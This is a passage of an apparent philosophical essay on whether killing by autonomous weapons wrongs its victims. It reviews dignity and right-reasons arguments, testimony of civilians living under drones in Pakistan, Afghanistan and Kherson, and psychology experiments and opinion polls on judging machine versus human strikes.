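Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that a victim suffers the same death whether a Hellfire missile comes from an autonomous aircraft, a remotely piloted drone or a crewed helicopter. Sparrow replies that an officer who launches an autonomous aircraft uses the whole system as a weapon, and that the system can be a disrespectful means of killing even if the missile isn't.

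Sparrow concedes that people may get used to these weapons, as they did to artillery and submarines, and that the argument from custom would then lapse. A soldier killed by software this year might therefore have a complaint that a soldier killed the same way in forty years would not. This is odd but not absurd, because gestures do become insulting or stop being insulting over time.

The more serious question is how bad the insult is. Kahn describes a university that sends a robot into a derelict building to exterminate disease-carrying vermin. Nobody minds, but he can see why doing the same to people might express contempt for them. He separates violations of basic dignity, such as torture, rape and enslavement, which attack a person's ability to direct their own life, from lesser violations. He counts contempt for a lawful target as a lesser violation and failure to protect civilians as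 a basic one. On this view, an officer should use the machine if it protects civilians better, even if doing so insults the enemy soldiers it kills.

That ranking seems right, since few people would let a family die to spare a soldier an insult. But it doesn't settle the original soldier's case, where a pilot and the software would have spared the same civilians. With no civilian lives depending on the choice, even a small insult would be a reason to use the pilot. Kahn accepts this, saying that if using the machine does express contempt, it will be wrong in many situations.

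It is less clear whether killing someone by machine expresses contempt. In the essay *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, Haiden (2025) imagines a newspaper that sends a critic with no appreciation of music to review a piano concert. Haiden thinks the newspaper shows the pianist some disrespect, even though the critic works hard and means well. But the pianist might also be pleased to have a widely read critic in the hall. The meaning of such acts depends partly on which of their features people attend to. An army that sends machines to spare civilians expresses something different from one that sends them because it cannot be bothered to look at the people it kills, but the soldier in the trench sees the same drone in both cases.

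### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, set out to find better grounds for the widespread moral aversion to autonomous weapons. They offer two objections, neither of which needs the concept of dignity. One is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. That objection has lost some force since 2015, because engineers now train most such systems on examples instead of writing out rules for them. The other would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes:

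1. In decisions about life and death, it matters morally that whoever decides acts for the right reasons, as well as doing the right thing.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons, because it has no beliefs or desires and takes nothing to be a reason.
3. So there is always something wrong with leaving such decisions to a machine.

They illustrate the first premise with a racist who joins the army in a just war because it lets him kill members of an ethnic group he hates. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets. They also consider a sociopath who fights lawfully but does not respond to moral considerations at all. Most people would be reluctant to send either man, and Purves and colleagues think a machine resembles the sociopath. Armies inevitably recruit a few sociopaths by accident, but a government that deploys autonomous weapons in large numbers is adopting a policy of fighting with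 the equivalent of sociopaths.

One answer is that the commander supplies the reasons. She wants to stop an armoured column from reaching a town, so she sends drones to destroy it. The software needs no reasons of its own, any more than a torpedo does. Someone who agrees with Purves and colleagues can reply that her reasons explain why she attacked the column, but not why the drone killed a particular soldier.

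That reply sets too strict a standard, because reasons for killing enemy soldiers are seldom personal. A rifleman usually shoots a man for belonging to the attacking force, and the commander has the same reason for sending the drones. The important question is whether her reason applies to the person the drone hits. If it dives at a tank crew because they are in one of the attacking force's tanks, her reason applies to them. If the software has learned from poor training data to attack anyone carrying something long and thin, and it kills a soldier carrying a stretcher pole, nobody had any reason to attack him on that ground. He might have been a lawful target anyway, but only by luck. The charge that the killing was arbitrary seems to me much stronger in his case than in the tank crew's.

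Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations could outweigh their objection, for instance if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept that the objection would apply to a clever mine that spared civilians, because it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine that kills whoever steps on it. Everyone should prefer the clever mine, so the objection cannot weigh very much on its own.

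This argument also does not show that the dead soldier was wronged. The racist in the example has a vicious character, and it may be wrong to send him to war, but it is less obvious that he wrongs the lawful enemies he shoots, since the decent man beside him might have killed them in the same way. Yet a judge who passes a correct sentence because he despises the prisoner's race does seem to wrong the prisoner, who has a right to an impartial hearing. Heyns and Asaro ask whether a soldier has a comparable claim, and the argument from reasons does not settle that question.

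### Whether consciousness is what matters

Heyns complains that machines are "bloodless" and do not apply their minds. Haiden thinks this misidentifies the problem. He imagines a machine that deliberates at length about how to preserve life, risks its own destruction to do so, and kills very rarely. Such a machine has something like a mind, and it may take more care over human life than an exhausted soldier would. Haiden suspects that opponents would still object because the machine is not conscious, so it feels nothing when it kills and nobody has to live with having made the final choice.

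This is a plausible explanation of why people recoil, but it has gaps as an argument, and Haiden himself concludes that the existing arguments do not show that an unconscious killer necessarily violates anyone's dignity. Consciousness does not guarantee that a killer respects the victim, since sociopaths are conscious. An AI-directed strike also involves a conscious person, the commander, who has to live with having launched the weapon. And if engineers one day built a conscious weapon, few opponents would withdraw their objection, and most would probably also object on the weapon's behalf.

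### A soldier, a civilian and a bystander

Birnbacher thinks autonomous weapons could threaten the dignity of civilians but not of soldiers, who "are part of the game", in a phrase Zając quotes from him. By dignity he means a short list of basic individual rights. Sharkey reports that these include the rights not to be severely humiliated, to have a minimum quality of life, and not to be used merely as a means to other people's ends. Birnbacher agrees that autonomous weapons could violate such rights by filling civilians with dread, but he does not think being selected by a machine is demeaning in itself.

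Zając, who otherwise draws heavily on Birnbacher, rejects this exclusion. An enemy may lawfully kill soldiers in war, but not by treachery or in ways that cause unnecessary suffering. Soldiers therefore have some rights about how they are killed, and the dispute is over whether these include a right not to be chosen by a machine. Rosert and Sauer add that a campaign against autonomous weapons based only on the danger to civilians implies that using them against soldiers is acceptable.

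The soldier is the better test, because if the software identifies him correctly, his only complaint is that a machine selected him. When software mistakes a farmer for a fighter and kills him, the farmer has the complaint that any civilian would have, and learning that software rather than a pilot made the mistake adds little to it. So anyone who believes that selection by a machine is a wrong in itself must accept that it wrongs enemy soldiers, including one who was shelling a town when the drone found him.

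The question is harder to answer for bystanders. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was probably heading for a propane tank, and no person or machine had selected them. Legally, they were incidental casualties, people killed in an attack on something else. Attackers may cause such deaths only if the target is lawful and the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.

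Heyns has expressed different views on incidental victims. Zając quotes him as writing in 2014 that dignity mainly protects people whom an attacker targets, rather than incidental casualties. In a later article, Heyns wrote that autonomous weapons reduce people to objects, and "even more clearly" so when the victims are incidental. This seems understandable, because the software at least detects a soldier it targets, while a program that detects only fuel tanks records nothing about a student standing nearby.

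But if nothing selected her, she cannot complain that a machine chose her. Her complaint is that the people who sent an explosive drone to a gas station beside an apartment building failed in their duty to take her into account. She would have the same complaint if they had fired a shell. Nagel's principle does not obviously apply to her case, because it concerns what people do to one another intentionally. The argument from right reasons does not obviously apply either, if no machine made a decision about her life.

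Software can still affect a bystander's chances. A pilot watching the video might notice people near the fuel tank and turn away, which a program that recognises only fuel tanks cannot do. Engineers could teach it to recognise people and abort the attack whenever it detected any. An army might find that too restrictive and prefer software that estimates how many people are nearby and attacks if the tank is valuable enough. That software would probably kill fewer bystanders than the program that recognises only fuel tanks. But Heyns's objection to it would be stronger, because it would be deciding how many strangers' lives a fuel tank is worth, which he regards as one of the judgements least suited to a machine.

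### Two strikes by the same drone

Baker's essay for The Strategy Bridge describes an optionally autonomous drone that looks the same from outside in either mode. Such a drone removes most of the differences these arguments rely on. On Monday a pilot flies one over a valley, picks out a soldier and kills him. On Tuesday the commander switches an identical drone to autonomous mode, and it kills another soldier in the same trench. Both men are lawful targets, and neither sees the strike coming.

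Sparrow's reply about the Hellfire missile is less useful here, because the system is the same on both days except for one setting. The two soldiers may have appeared as identical pale shapes on the same camera. The difference is that on Monday a person looked at the image before the soldier died.

How much this matters depends on what the pilot did. If she watched Monday's soldier for ten minutes, made sure he was not wounded, and asked herself whether killing him would achieve anything, then she gave him consideration that Tuesday's soldier did not receive. But if she fired at the first uniformed soldier she saw near the end of a long shift, or if she was the racist from the earlier example, then nobody gave Monday's soldier that consideration either, and he died for a worse reason than Tuesday's soldier did.

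So none of these arguments can show that an AI-directed killing is always worse than an otherwise identical human-directed one. They can show at most that a human operator gives the target a chance of proper consideration. I find it plausible that an attacker owes the target this chance when a pilot would have a clear view and enough time, and would be no less effective than the machine and no more dangerous to civilians. If the pilot would have only two seconds and a blurred picture, an attacker who withholds the chance deprives the target of very little.

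### If nobody ever found out

Some of these arguments concern the duties of the person who kills, and others the rights of the person killed, a distinction Sharkey takes from a report for Germany's Böll Foundation. Neither kind of wrong has to depend on anyone discovering it, just as the stranger's nap in someone else's bed was wrong even if the owner never found out. If an attacker must weigh a life before taking it, failing to do so is wrong even if no record of the attack survives. The same holds for treating someone as an object and for leaving a decision to a machine that cannot act for reasons.

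Nagel wrote of the attitude behind an attack that the person on the receiving end "should be able to recognize it and identify himself as its object". Read literally, this requires that the victim be able to perceive the attitude. Neither of the soldiers in the valley could, nor can most people killed without warning by a bomb or shell. If a killing is disrespectful because the victim can't perceive the attitude behind it, Monday's strike was as disrespectful as Tuesday's. Sparrow's argument, by contrast, requires only a relation between persons, which can exist without the victim's knowledge.

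The argument from custom requires people to share an understanding that killing by machine is an insult, but they need not know about the particular strike. A soldier who secretly mutilates a corpse knows what his society thinks of it, and a commander who sets the switch can know what hers thinks of killing by machine. If almost nobody in her society or the enemy's had heard of autonomous weapons, there would be no custom to violate.

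Other parts of the objection do depend on what people believe. Heyns replies to "when you are dead, you are dead" that knowing a machine might one day kill them affects the dignity of everyone at risk while they are still alive. To be affected in this way, people need to know that such weapons are in use, but not which strikes software directed. The distress of relatives and the dread that Birnbacher describes also depend on what people believe, whether or not it is true.

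## How people living under remote and automated attack describe it

Birnbacher predicts that autonomous weapons could fill civilians with dread. The nearest thing to a test is to ask people who have lived under armed drones, but where researchers have done this most thoroughly, humans flew the drones and chose the targets. Before blaming a harm on automation, it is worth checking whether people already suffered it when humans made the choice.

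### North Waziristan

In 2004 the United States began firing missiles from drones at suspected militants in northwest Pakistan. *Living Under Drones* (2012), a report from Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law, draws on more than 130 interviews. Of these, 69 were with people from North Waziristan, a district on the Afghan border, who had survived or seen strikes, lived under surveillance, or lost relatives.

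The researchers could not enter the district, because it was dangerous and the Pakistani military kept foreigners out, so the interviewees travelled to Islamabad or Peshawar. Nearly all were men, since custom and poor security kept most women from making the journey. The Foundation for Fundamental Rights, a legal charity that represents drone victims, helped arrange most of the interviews, and nine of the 69 were its clients. The charity and its British partner Reprieve, which had suggested the study, paid for most of the travel. The law schools designed the study and wrote it up independently, but a charity for drone victims mostly knows people whom drones have harmed. Although the interviews are good evidence of what people suffered, they are therefore a weak basis for estimating how many suffered it. The study also reports that some people in the region supported strikes on the armed groups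 that were killing civilians there.

Many of the interviewees appear under pseudonyms. Mohammad Kausar, a father of three, compared the drones to a mosquito because he could hear them even when he couldn't see them. Saeed Yayha, a day labourer injured by shrapnel, would turn on the light when drones came at night and sit looking at it. Haroon Quddoos, a taxi driver, survived one missile but was injured by a second as he ran from his burning car. He said people expected a strike whether they were driving, farming or playing cards at home.

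People could tell from the sound that an aircraft was there, but not whom it was targeting. The American journalist David Rohde, whom the Taliban held captive in the region for months, wrote that it was "impossible to determine who or what they are tracking". His captors were also frightened, although they had a much better idea than most people of why a drone might target them.

### Guessing what makes someone a target

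The United States at first aimed mainly at named leaders. Under President Obama it made far more use of "signature strikes", which target unidentified men because they show characteristics that officials associate with terrorism. The government never published those characteristics. According to a New York Times report that the study cites, some officials joked that the CIA took any "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a terrorist training camp. The government also counted every military-age man killed in a strike as a combatant, unless evidence later cleared him.

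The signature used in a signature strike resembles the target profile of an autonomous weapon, because both describe a kind of person instead of a particular one. In a signature strike, people decide whether the men on the screen fit the description. Those men have to guess what not to do, as they would if an autonomous weapon were using a secret target profile.

Many interviewees guessed that it was dangerous to gather. In March 2011 a strike hit a jirga, a meeting at which elders settle disputes, and killed about forty people. Khalil Khan, whose father died in the strike, said everybody seemed to conclude that they could no longer hold a jirga. Umar Ashraf, sitting in a small circle with the interviewer and the translator, said people no longer liked to sit together like that. Sameer Rahman stopped his children from visiting houses that had guests. Others stayed away from funerals because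 drones had struck mourners, and some parents took their children out of school.

People also learned to leave the injured where they lay, because a second missile often followed the first. A strike in January 2009 fractured the skull of Faheem Qureshi, a teenager. He walked out of the rubble by himself, and he believes his neighbours would have come too late to save him. One humanitarian organisation made its staff wait six hours before going to the site of a strike.

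These precautions had some basis, but they could not reliably keep anyone safe, because even someone who behaved innocently might be standing near a target. Safdar Dawar, who led a journalists' union, worried that the man walking next to him in the market or praying beside him in the mosque might be one.

Many Waziris believed that paid informants dropped small tracking chips into cars and houses, and that drone missiles struck wherever a chip was. Sameer Rahman was "pretty sure" that if you held a chip in your finger, the missile would hit your finger. The researchers could not establish whether the chips existed.

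According to this theory, whoever planted the chip chose the target, and that person might be a neighbour with a grudge. Umar Ashraf said that people put chips on their enemies' houses for revenge. Sayed Majid's village watched strangers in case they were carrying a chip.

The Waziris could not tell how the attackers chose their targets, but it mattered a great deal to them, and their belief about it affected whom they trusted. Someone who thinks an analyst is watching will try not to look suspicious, while someone who thinks missiles follow chips will search the car and worry about the neighbours. This counts against premise 2 of the no-difference argument, that what people cannot tell makes no difference to them.

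### What psychiatrists reported

Pakistani psychiatrists told the researchers that their Waziri patients suffered from post-traumatic stress disorder and "anticipatory anxiety", a persistent worry about harm to come. One treated a woman who had shaking fits and screamed and cried, and eventually learned that she had seen a drone destroy a neighbour's house. Other patients complained only of headaches, backaches or indigestion, which two psychiatrists attributed partly to a culture that discourages people from admitting distress. Some interviewees took tranquillisers or antidepressants, including Yayha, who said his pills soothed him for half an hour.

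These are clinicians' impressions rather than measurements. The psychiatrists saw people who had sought help, and the study did not compare them with people from a similar district that had no drones. The Taliban's presence in North Waziristan and the history of fighting there between armed groups and the Pakistani army could have produced the same symptoms. Nearly all the interviewees who described a decline in community life dated it to the start of the drone programme, but they had come to be interviewed about drones, which may have influenced their answers.

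To learn what automation adds to the distress, researchers would need to compare people living under piloted drones with people living under autonomous ones, and find out what each group believed was overhead. A clinical study of North Waziristan alone, however good, could not make that comparison.

### Being watched by someone

*The Drone Interface* (Edney-Browne 2020) draws on 29 Afghans, whom Alex Edney-Browne interviewed in Afghanistan and Greece in 2017, and five veterans of the US Air Force's drone programme. She asked people directly about whoever was at the other end of the drone. Only two of the Afghans were women, which she regrets. She opposes drone warfare and wants her research to help end it. Her interviews are most useful for the specific actions people describe, because these depend less on her politics than her conclusions do.

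Mohammed and Amidullah farmed in a village in Wardak province where families drew lots for turns at a shared water supply, some of them in the middle of the night. If Mohammed heard a drone during his turn, he switched off his flashlight and went home. The water ran to waste, and his wheat dried out until his next turn. Amidullah thought the military assumed that only insurgents used flashlights. The two men asked the Afghan army to explain to the Americans that farmers work at night, but Edney-Browne reports that drone attacks on civilians continued.

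Other interviewees also tried to see themselves as an American would. Abdul, whose brother was killed by a drone in 2015, no longer stayed the night with bereaved friends, although his culture values this as a comfort. Ahmad, a 21-year-old volunteer teacher, had stopped joking with his friends until late on summer evenings. He compared his life to being in a big prison.

Part of what people feared was being seen. Wahab's family closed the curtains to keep the military from seeing the women of the household, and some women went indoors when they heard a drone, leaving their work or their neighbours. One of the veterans confirmed that crews watched people at funerals, on birthdays and during sex, and said that this came to seem normal. But Edney-Browne found that American soldiers in Afghanistan had spread exaggerated accounts of what drones could see, so some people felt more exposed than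 they were.

Automation might remove one harm of drone surveillance. A woman who goes indoors because strange men may be watching her might feel less need to if only software were watching. But she might also reasonably think that the drone could be recording and that men could watch the footage later. Edney-Browne's interviewees could not compare surveillance by people with surveillance by software alone, because people were watching them.

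Research on other places is thin. *The Human Cost of Remote Warfare in Yemen* draws on interviews with 49 people, most of them from Marib, about living below drones. It argues that casualty figures miss the effects on livelihoods, education and mental health. In *Drones, Afghanistan, and beyond*, Page and Williams (2021) note that very few scholars have studied the use of drones in Afghanistan, although it is one of the countries drones have affected most.

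### Kherson

The people in Wardak and North Waziristan mostly feared that someone would mistake them for fighters. In the Ukrainian city of Kherson, people had reason to fear that the pilot knew they were civilians and would attack them anyway. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that some residents call the attacks a "human safari".

*Hunted From Above* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) documents at least 45 Russian drone strikes in Kherson that appeared to target civilians or civilian property deliberately. It draws on interviews with 59 people, including 36 survivors and witnesses, and on 83 videos that channels linked to the Russian military posted on Telegram. The city council counted at least 30 people killed and 483 injured by drones between May and mid-December 2024. Human Rights Watch did not study attacks on clearly military targets, so its work cannot show what share of Russian drone strikes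 there hit civilians.

The drones were small quadcopters that sent live video to pilots up to 25 kilometres away. On 28 September 2024 one took off from a roof and followed Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, for nearly 300 metres as she cycled along a main road. It dropped a grenade that injured her neck, leg and rib. Tetiana Kravchuk, a lawyer, was walking home after feeding a neighbour's dog when a drone chased her into some trees. She heard it circling closer until it was four metres above her, and then it attacked. A drone's grenade knocked Andrii Loukin, a car mechanic, off his bicycle, and the drone hovered over him for several minutes before it left.

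Victims in Kherson sometimes got an answer that people in North Waziristan never did, because the attackers published it. In eight cases, Human Rights Watch matched a witness's account with a video from a Russian channel. One channel posted footage of Pavlenko with a caption calling her a Ukrainian soldier whom the drone had "accurately eliminated", although she was a civilian and had survived. Nataliia's father was driving the grocer's van that a drone hit in August 2024, and she could watch the attack because a channel posted the footage that evening. CounterVortex's *UN inquiry sees Russian 'crimes against humanity' in Ukraine —again* reports that other posts mocked civilians running from drones, calling them "athletes" and suggesting that morning runs were healthy.

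UN Geneva's *My husband died in my arms* (2025) reports that United Nations investigators concluded that the attacks amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. The investigators, the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025), also examined Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilian targets in the region, but could not corroborate them because the Russian authorities did not cooperate.

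The Russian channels posted maps of "red zones" covering two areas where thousands of people still lived, and warned that drones would attack any moving vehicle there. People in North Waziristan suffered partly because nobody told them what would make someone a target, but knowing the announced criterion hardly helped people in Kherson. Nastya, an ambulance medic, gave up her car for a bicycle and then found that the drones were "hunting cyclists as well". Many people left, and the population of one of the areas, the suburb of Antonivka, fell from 4,570 to 2,300 between May and December 2024.

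These attacks are hard to reconcile with the view that a human operator protects people on the ground. The pilots had good cameras and plenty of time, which made mercy possible, but some of them used both to hunt people. Sparrow's argument about respect requires a relation between persons, and in Kherson that relation existed but was one of contempt.

Replacing drone pilots with software would not necessarily make the people of Antonivka any safer. "Any moving vehicle in this area" is a very simple target profile. A commander who wanted to empty the suburb could give that instruction to software, which would carry it out without a pilot's fatigue or second thoughts. Automation would remove the cruelty of pilots who enjoy the chase, but the order would still be cruel, and somebody could still post the footage and joke about it.

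### When software found the target

Barakat, the Syrian labourer who lost his arm near Barisha in 2019, is one of the few survivors whose account can be matched to a strike known to have involved software. According to Shabibi, he told NPR that he and his friends had bought coffee on the road, had pumpkin seeds with them and were having fun. When the helicopters attacked, he did not know what was happening and was only trying to escape death. He said this before Project Maven's role became public, so his account cannot show what he thinks of that role.

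If he has since learned that software detected the vehicle, he might feel that this makes his injury worse. Or he might blame the men who decided to fire and think it matters little how they found him.

Accounts of AI targeting in Gaza and Iran have come largely from the attackers' side. The magazine +972 relied for its investigation of the Lavender program on Israeli intelligence officers, who can describe how quickly they approved a target but not what the approval means to a family that lost someone. Commentators often speak on victims' behalf. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target is "not verifying anything", but quotes nobody who has lived through an attack. It also warns that software trained on past signature strikes could repeat their mistakes, such as treating any man of military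 age in a particular town as a target. The fear is reasonable, but the article does not identify a system that has learned to do this.

A resident of Gaza can learn from the news that Lavender existed, but would need the Israeli military's records to learn whether it marked a particular cousin. A bereaved father's statement that a computer killed his son is therefore good evidence of what he believes and how it hurts him, but it does little to establish how the military chose the target. The same caution applies to a survivor who insists that a person must have decided. People in Lebanon, Iran and Ukraine who suspect that software selected a relative are usually in the same position.

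The relatives of the three people who died in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 are an exception, because they can read a fairly detailed account of what the drone's software was searching for. If it offends them that a program selected the gas station for attack, their offence is based on more than rumour.

### Distance, secrecy and automation

Several of the harms in this testimony come from distance. A person in Wardak could not shout an explanation to a pilot on another continent, and people in Kherson could not reason with one across the river. Ahmad's feeling of imprisonment and Quddoos's constant expectation of a strike both come from living under a weapon that stays overhead for hours while the people who control it are out of reach. An autonomous drone would have the same effect, and could make it worse, because an army that does not need a pilot for each drone can keep more of them in the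 air.

Secrecy explains other harms, such as the fear of gathering and the suspicion about chips. Governments can keep their targeting criteria secret whether people or software apply them. In principle, software could help, because an army could publish a fixed target profile and people could learn to avoid matching it. Farmers would have little to fear from a weapon they knew attacked only tanks. But a detailed profile would also show enemy fighters how to avoid the weapon, and it would help civilians only if they believed it.

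Secrecy also hurts people after a strike. The United States paid compensation for some civilian harm in Afghanistan but made no coordinated effort to do so in Pakistan. Pakistani authorities offered money in a few cases, and many Waziris refused it. Abdul Qayyum Khan, who lost his son in a strike, said, "I don't want to sell my son." Another man refused because he thought the Pakistani government was involved in the strikes. These relatives cared who was responsible, not only about the money's practical value, which is evidence against the idea that only the outcome matters to the people affected. But they were concerned with which government was to blame, and their refusals do not show whether they would also care if a program rather than a pilot had directed the strike.

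The harm most plausibly specific to automation is that victims no longer have anyone to appeal to. In Pakistan, a project called "Not a Bug Splat" displayed a huge portrait of a child who had lost her parents and two siblings in a drone strike. The artists hoped that drone operators would see her face, which makes sense only if a person is watching. The Afghan farmers who wrote the message about flashlights likewise assumed that an American could understand it and change his mind.

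People in the drone programme are sometimes receptive to such appeals. All five veterans in Edney-Browne's study felt some responsibility for the people they had watched, and some later campaigned against the programme. One was training as a nurse and hoped to help Pakistanis injured by drones. But she found that resistance within the Air Force was too slight to prevent much suffering, and remorse after a strike cannot help the people it killed. Human operators gave people a small chance of being understood, which automation would remove.

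The studies from Pakistan, Afghanistan and Kherson were about drones flown by people, and none asked interviewees whether they would mind more or less if software had chosen the targets. *Living Under Drones* is evidence about human-directed strikes, so it does not prove that autonomous weapons terrorise civilians. The interviews also do not show that automation would add nothing to civilians' fear, since the people interviewed had no experience of it.

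A researcher could ask survivors of strikes like the one in Zaporizhzhia the question, but would face an ethical problem. Some relatives may not know that software was involved. The interviewer would have to tell them before asking how they feel about it, and telling them might cause the distress that the study was meant to measure.

The dignity objection is mainly about people who have been killed, and they cannot be interviewed. Researchers could, however, ask soldiers at the front whether they would rather face a pilot or a program, and how strongly they would object to the other. Gureghian Hall believes that mistreating a body wrongs the person who was once alive and would have objected. If so, a soldier's objections while alive might bear on whether being killed by a machine wronged him, though an army could not be expected to honour each enemy's preference.

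## Whether people judge machine and human strikes differently

Most experiments on AI-directed strikes describe a strike to people who are in no danger and ask what they think of it. The best evidence about how harm feels to the victim comes from a study that used electric shocks and was unrelated to weapons.

### Shocks that somebody meant

Gray and Wegner (2008), in *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, tested whether a shock hurts more when another person intends it. Each volunteer met a partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters, then went into a separate room. A screen showed pairs of tasks, and the volunteer believed the partner was choosing between them. In some pairs, one task was to receive a shock on the wrist and rate the discomfort, and the other was to compare the pitch of tones.

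One group saw the partner choose the shock. The other group saw the partner choose the tones but got the shock anyway, after being told that the experimenters had swapped the two options without the partner's knowledge. The experimenters had set each volunteer's voltage beforehand at a level that person found very uncomfortable.

Among the 43 people in the analysis, those who thought the shocks were intended rated their discomfort at an average of 3.62 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.00 for those who thought the shocks were unintended. The two groups' ratings had not differed significantly in practice rounds, before the partner was involved. Only the people who thought the shocks were unintended got used to them. The sample is small, and a gap this large would appear about three times in a hundred if intention made no difference, so the true effect could be much smaller.

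The partner followed a script in both groups and nobody had decided to hurt anyone out of malice, so the extra discomfort came entirely from what people believed.

A survivor of a strike might learn that an officer chose him, that an officer sent a drone to attack anyone who matched a profile, as he did, or that a drone heading for a fuel tank hit him by accident. Gray and Wegner compared cases similar to the first and the last. If their result applies to strikes, a survivor who learns that somebody chose him will suffer more than one who learns that nobody meant to hit him. People in Kherson who watched footage of a pilot chasing them had clear evidence that somebody meant to hit them.

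An AI-directed strike on a soldier usually targets whoever matches a profile, a case the experiment did not include. The commander intended to kill anyone who matched, so the soldier's injury is not an accident, but nobody had him in particular in mind. The injury might sting like a shock given on purpose or fade like one given by mistake.

Gray later found that kindness has the opposite effect to malice. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that people felt significantly less pain when they thought a partner was shocking them to help them win money than when they thought the shocks were malicious or accidental. In another experiment, people enjoyed an electric massage more when a caring partner switched on the pad than when an indifferent computer did, though the massages were identical.

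The massage experiment comes closest to comparing a human's choice with a machine's, but the human in it was kind, and a drone pilot is not kind to the people he attacks. Together, the experiments suggest that people respond to whether somebody means them well or ill, and that their reaction to an indifferent machine would fall somewhere between the two. If so, some victims could be slightly relieved to learn that software made the choice, which most people who raise the dignity objection would not expect.

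Onlookers may be poor judges of how intent affects a victim's pain. In *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments*, participants rated the victim's pain across several scenarios as slightly higher when the harm was accidental than when it was intended. Gray and Wegner's volunteers reported the opposite about their own pain.

### Blame for a pilot and for a machine

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) used a dilemma adapted from the film *Eye in the Sky*. A missile can kill terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but a child has entered the blast zone. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike. Depending on the version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the missile or cancels the attack. The researchers recruited 720 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, showed each of them one version,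 and asked whether the decision was morally wrong and how much blame the pilot or machine deserved, from 0 to 100.

Many participants rejected the idea that a machine could make a moral decision, giving explanations such as "it's a machine". The researchers excluded these people, who made up 51% of those who read about the drone and 29% of those who read about the AI.

Among the rest, 15% thought the pilot was wrong to launch and 26% thought he was wrong to cancel. More objected to the machines launching (28%) than cancelling (20%). After allowing for overall differences between agents and between decisions, the pilot also received about 7 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the machines received about 7 points less.

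To test whether people held the pilot and the machines to different standards, the researchers asked new participants what the pilot or machine *should* do, before revealing what it did. About 83% said the pilot should launch, 83% said the AI should, and 80% said the drone should. Malle and colleagues concluded that people expected the same of each but accepted different excuses. A pilot follows orders by launching and defies them by canceling, whereas a machine seems further outside the chain of command.

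Two changes to the story supported this explanation. When the researchers dropped the word "autonomous" from all but the first mention of the drone, the difference between drone and pilot was no longer statistically significant. In a version where the commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, although this drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

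These results support the view that the choice between human and machine matters little, because people wanted the same decision from both and the differences in blame were small. But the exclusions removed the people most likely to see a difference in kind. The questions were also about the conduct of the pilot or machine. A participant could think the drone and the pilot equally blameless for launching, and still think that someone killed by the drone had a complaint that someone killed by the pilot did not.

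### Whether the machine should be deciding at all

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) found a much larger difference by asking whether it was acceptable for the machine to make the decision. In one of the paper's stories, an American drone over Baghdad detects a man in a crowded suburb who matches the description of a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or a computer called CompNet decides to fire. The man survives, but the missile kills four children on their way to school.

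Participants rated how permissible it was for the colonel and for the computer to decide. On a five-point scale, the colonel averaged 2.97 and the computer 1.69. The story described the colonel as capable of compassion and the computer as incapable of it, which might have influenced the ratings, but the scores were similar without those descriptions, at 2.77 and 1.65. In a further experiment with 485 people, some read that the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to civilians. They rated both the colonel and the computer higher, but the gap did not shrink significantly, so it was not merely due to people assuming that the computer would do worse.

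Participants also rated whether each decision-maker could think and whether it could feel things such as pain and fear. They gave the computer almost the lowest possible score for feeling, and the ratings of thinking and feeling statistically accounted for much of the gap. This fits Haiden's suspicion that people object to a killer that isn't conscious. However, when Bigman and Gray gave a medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, people thought it could feel more but found its decisions no more acceptable.

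In another medical experiment, they asked 100 people who should decide on a risky operation for a child. Of these, 64 chose a doctor advised by a computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer. Most people may therefore accept an officer working from a computer-generated target list, provided they imagine the officer thinking about the advice rather than approving each name in seconds.

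Only 7% of participants preferred the computer when it and the doctor both succeeded 75% of the time, but 72% preferred it when it succeeded 95% of the time. Other participants read about only the doctor or only the computer, and for them a better success rate made no significant difference. Relatives who learn that software chose a target will usually be more like this second group, because they hear about one strike without being told how often a pilot would have got it wrong.

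All these participants were Americans and Canadians on Mechanical Turk, who earned 20 or 30 cents in most of the experiments.

### Opinion polls and their context

Pollsters ask more broadly whether armies should use these weapons. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, 55% opposed autonomous weapons, and nearly 40% opposed them strongly. Carpenter (2013) reported in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* that opposition was highest among active-duty troops. They are the respondents most likely to face such weapons, but they may also have been thinking of the ones they would have to fight beside.

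Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, asked a version of her question but specified the circumstances. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) reports that opposition weakened substantially when the weapons were more militarily useful than the alternatives. Horowitz has also said, in a talk covered by The Colgate Maroon-News in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that moral qualms disappear when people hear that adversaries are already deploying the technology.

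Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected to using scenarios like these to measure moral opinion. The dispute matters in practice because campaigners cite opinion polls under a treaty provision that refers to the "dictates of public conscience". A bare question about autonomous weapons may prompt people to imagine robots running amok. But a scenario in which the alternative is defeat measures what people will tolerate, which includes many things they consider wrong. The fall in opposition that Horowitz found is therefore compatible with a sincere moral objection that other considerations outweigh.

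### Opposition when the machine is just as accurate

Rosendorf and colleagues studied how much of the opposition to autonomous weapons comes from fear of mistakes. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. In the scenario, a commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a remotely controlled drone or an autonomous one. Participants said which they would prefer.

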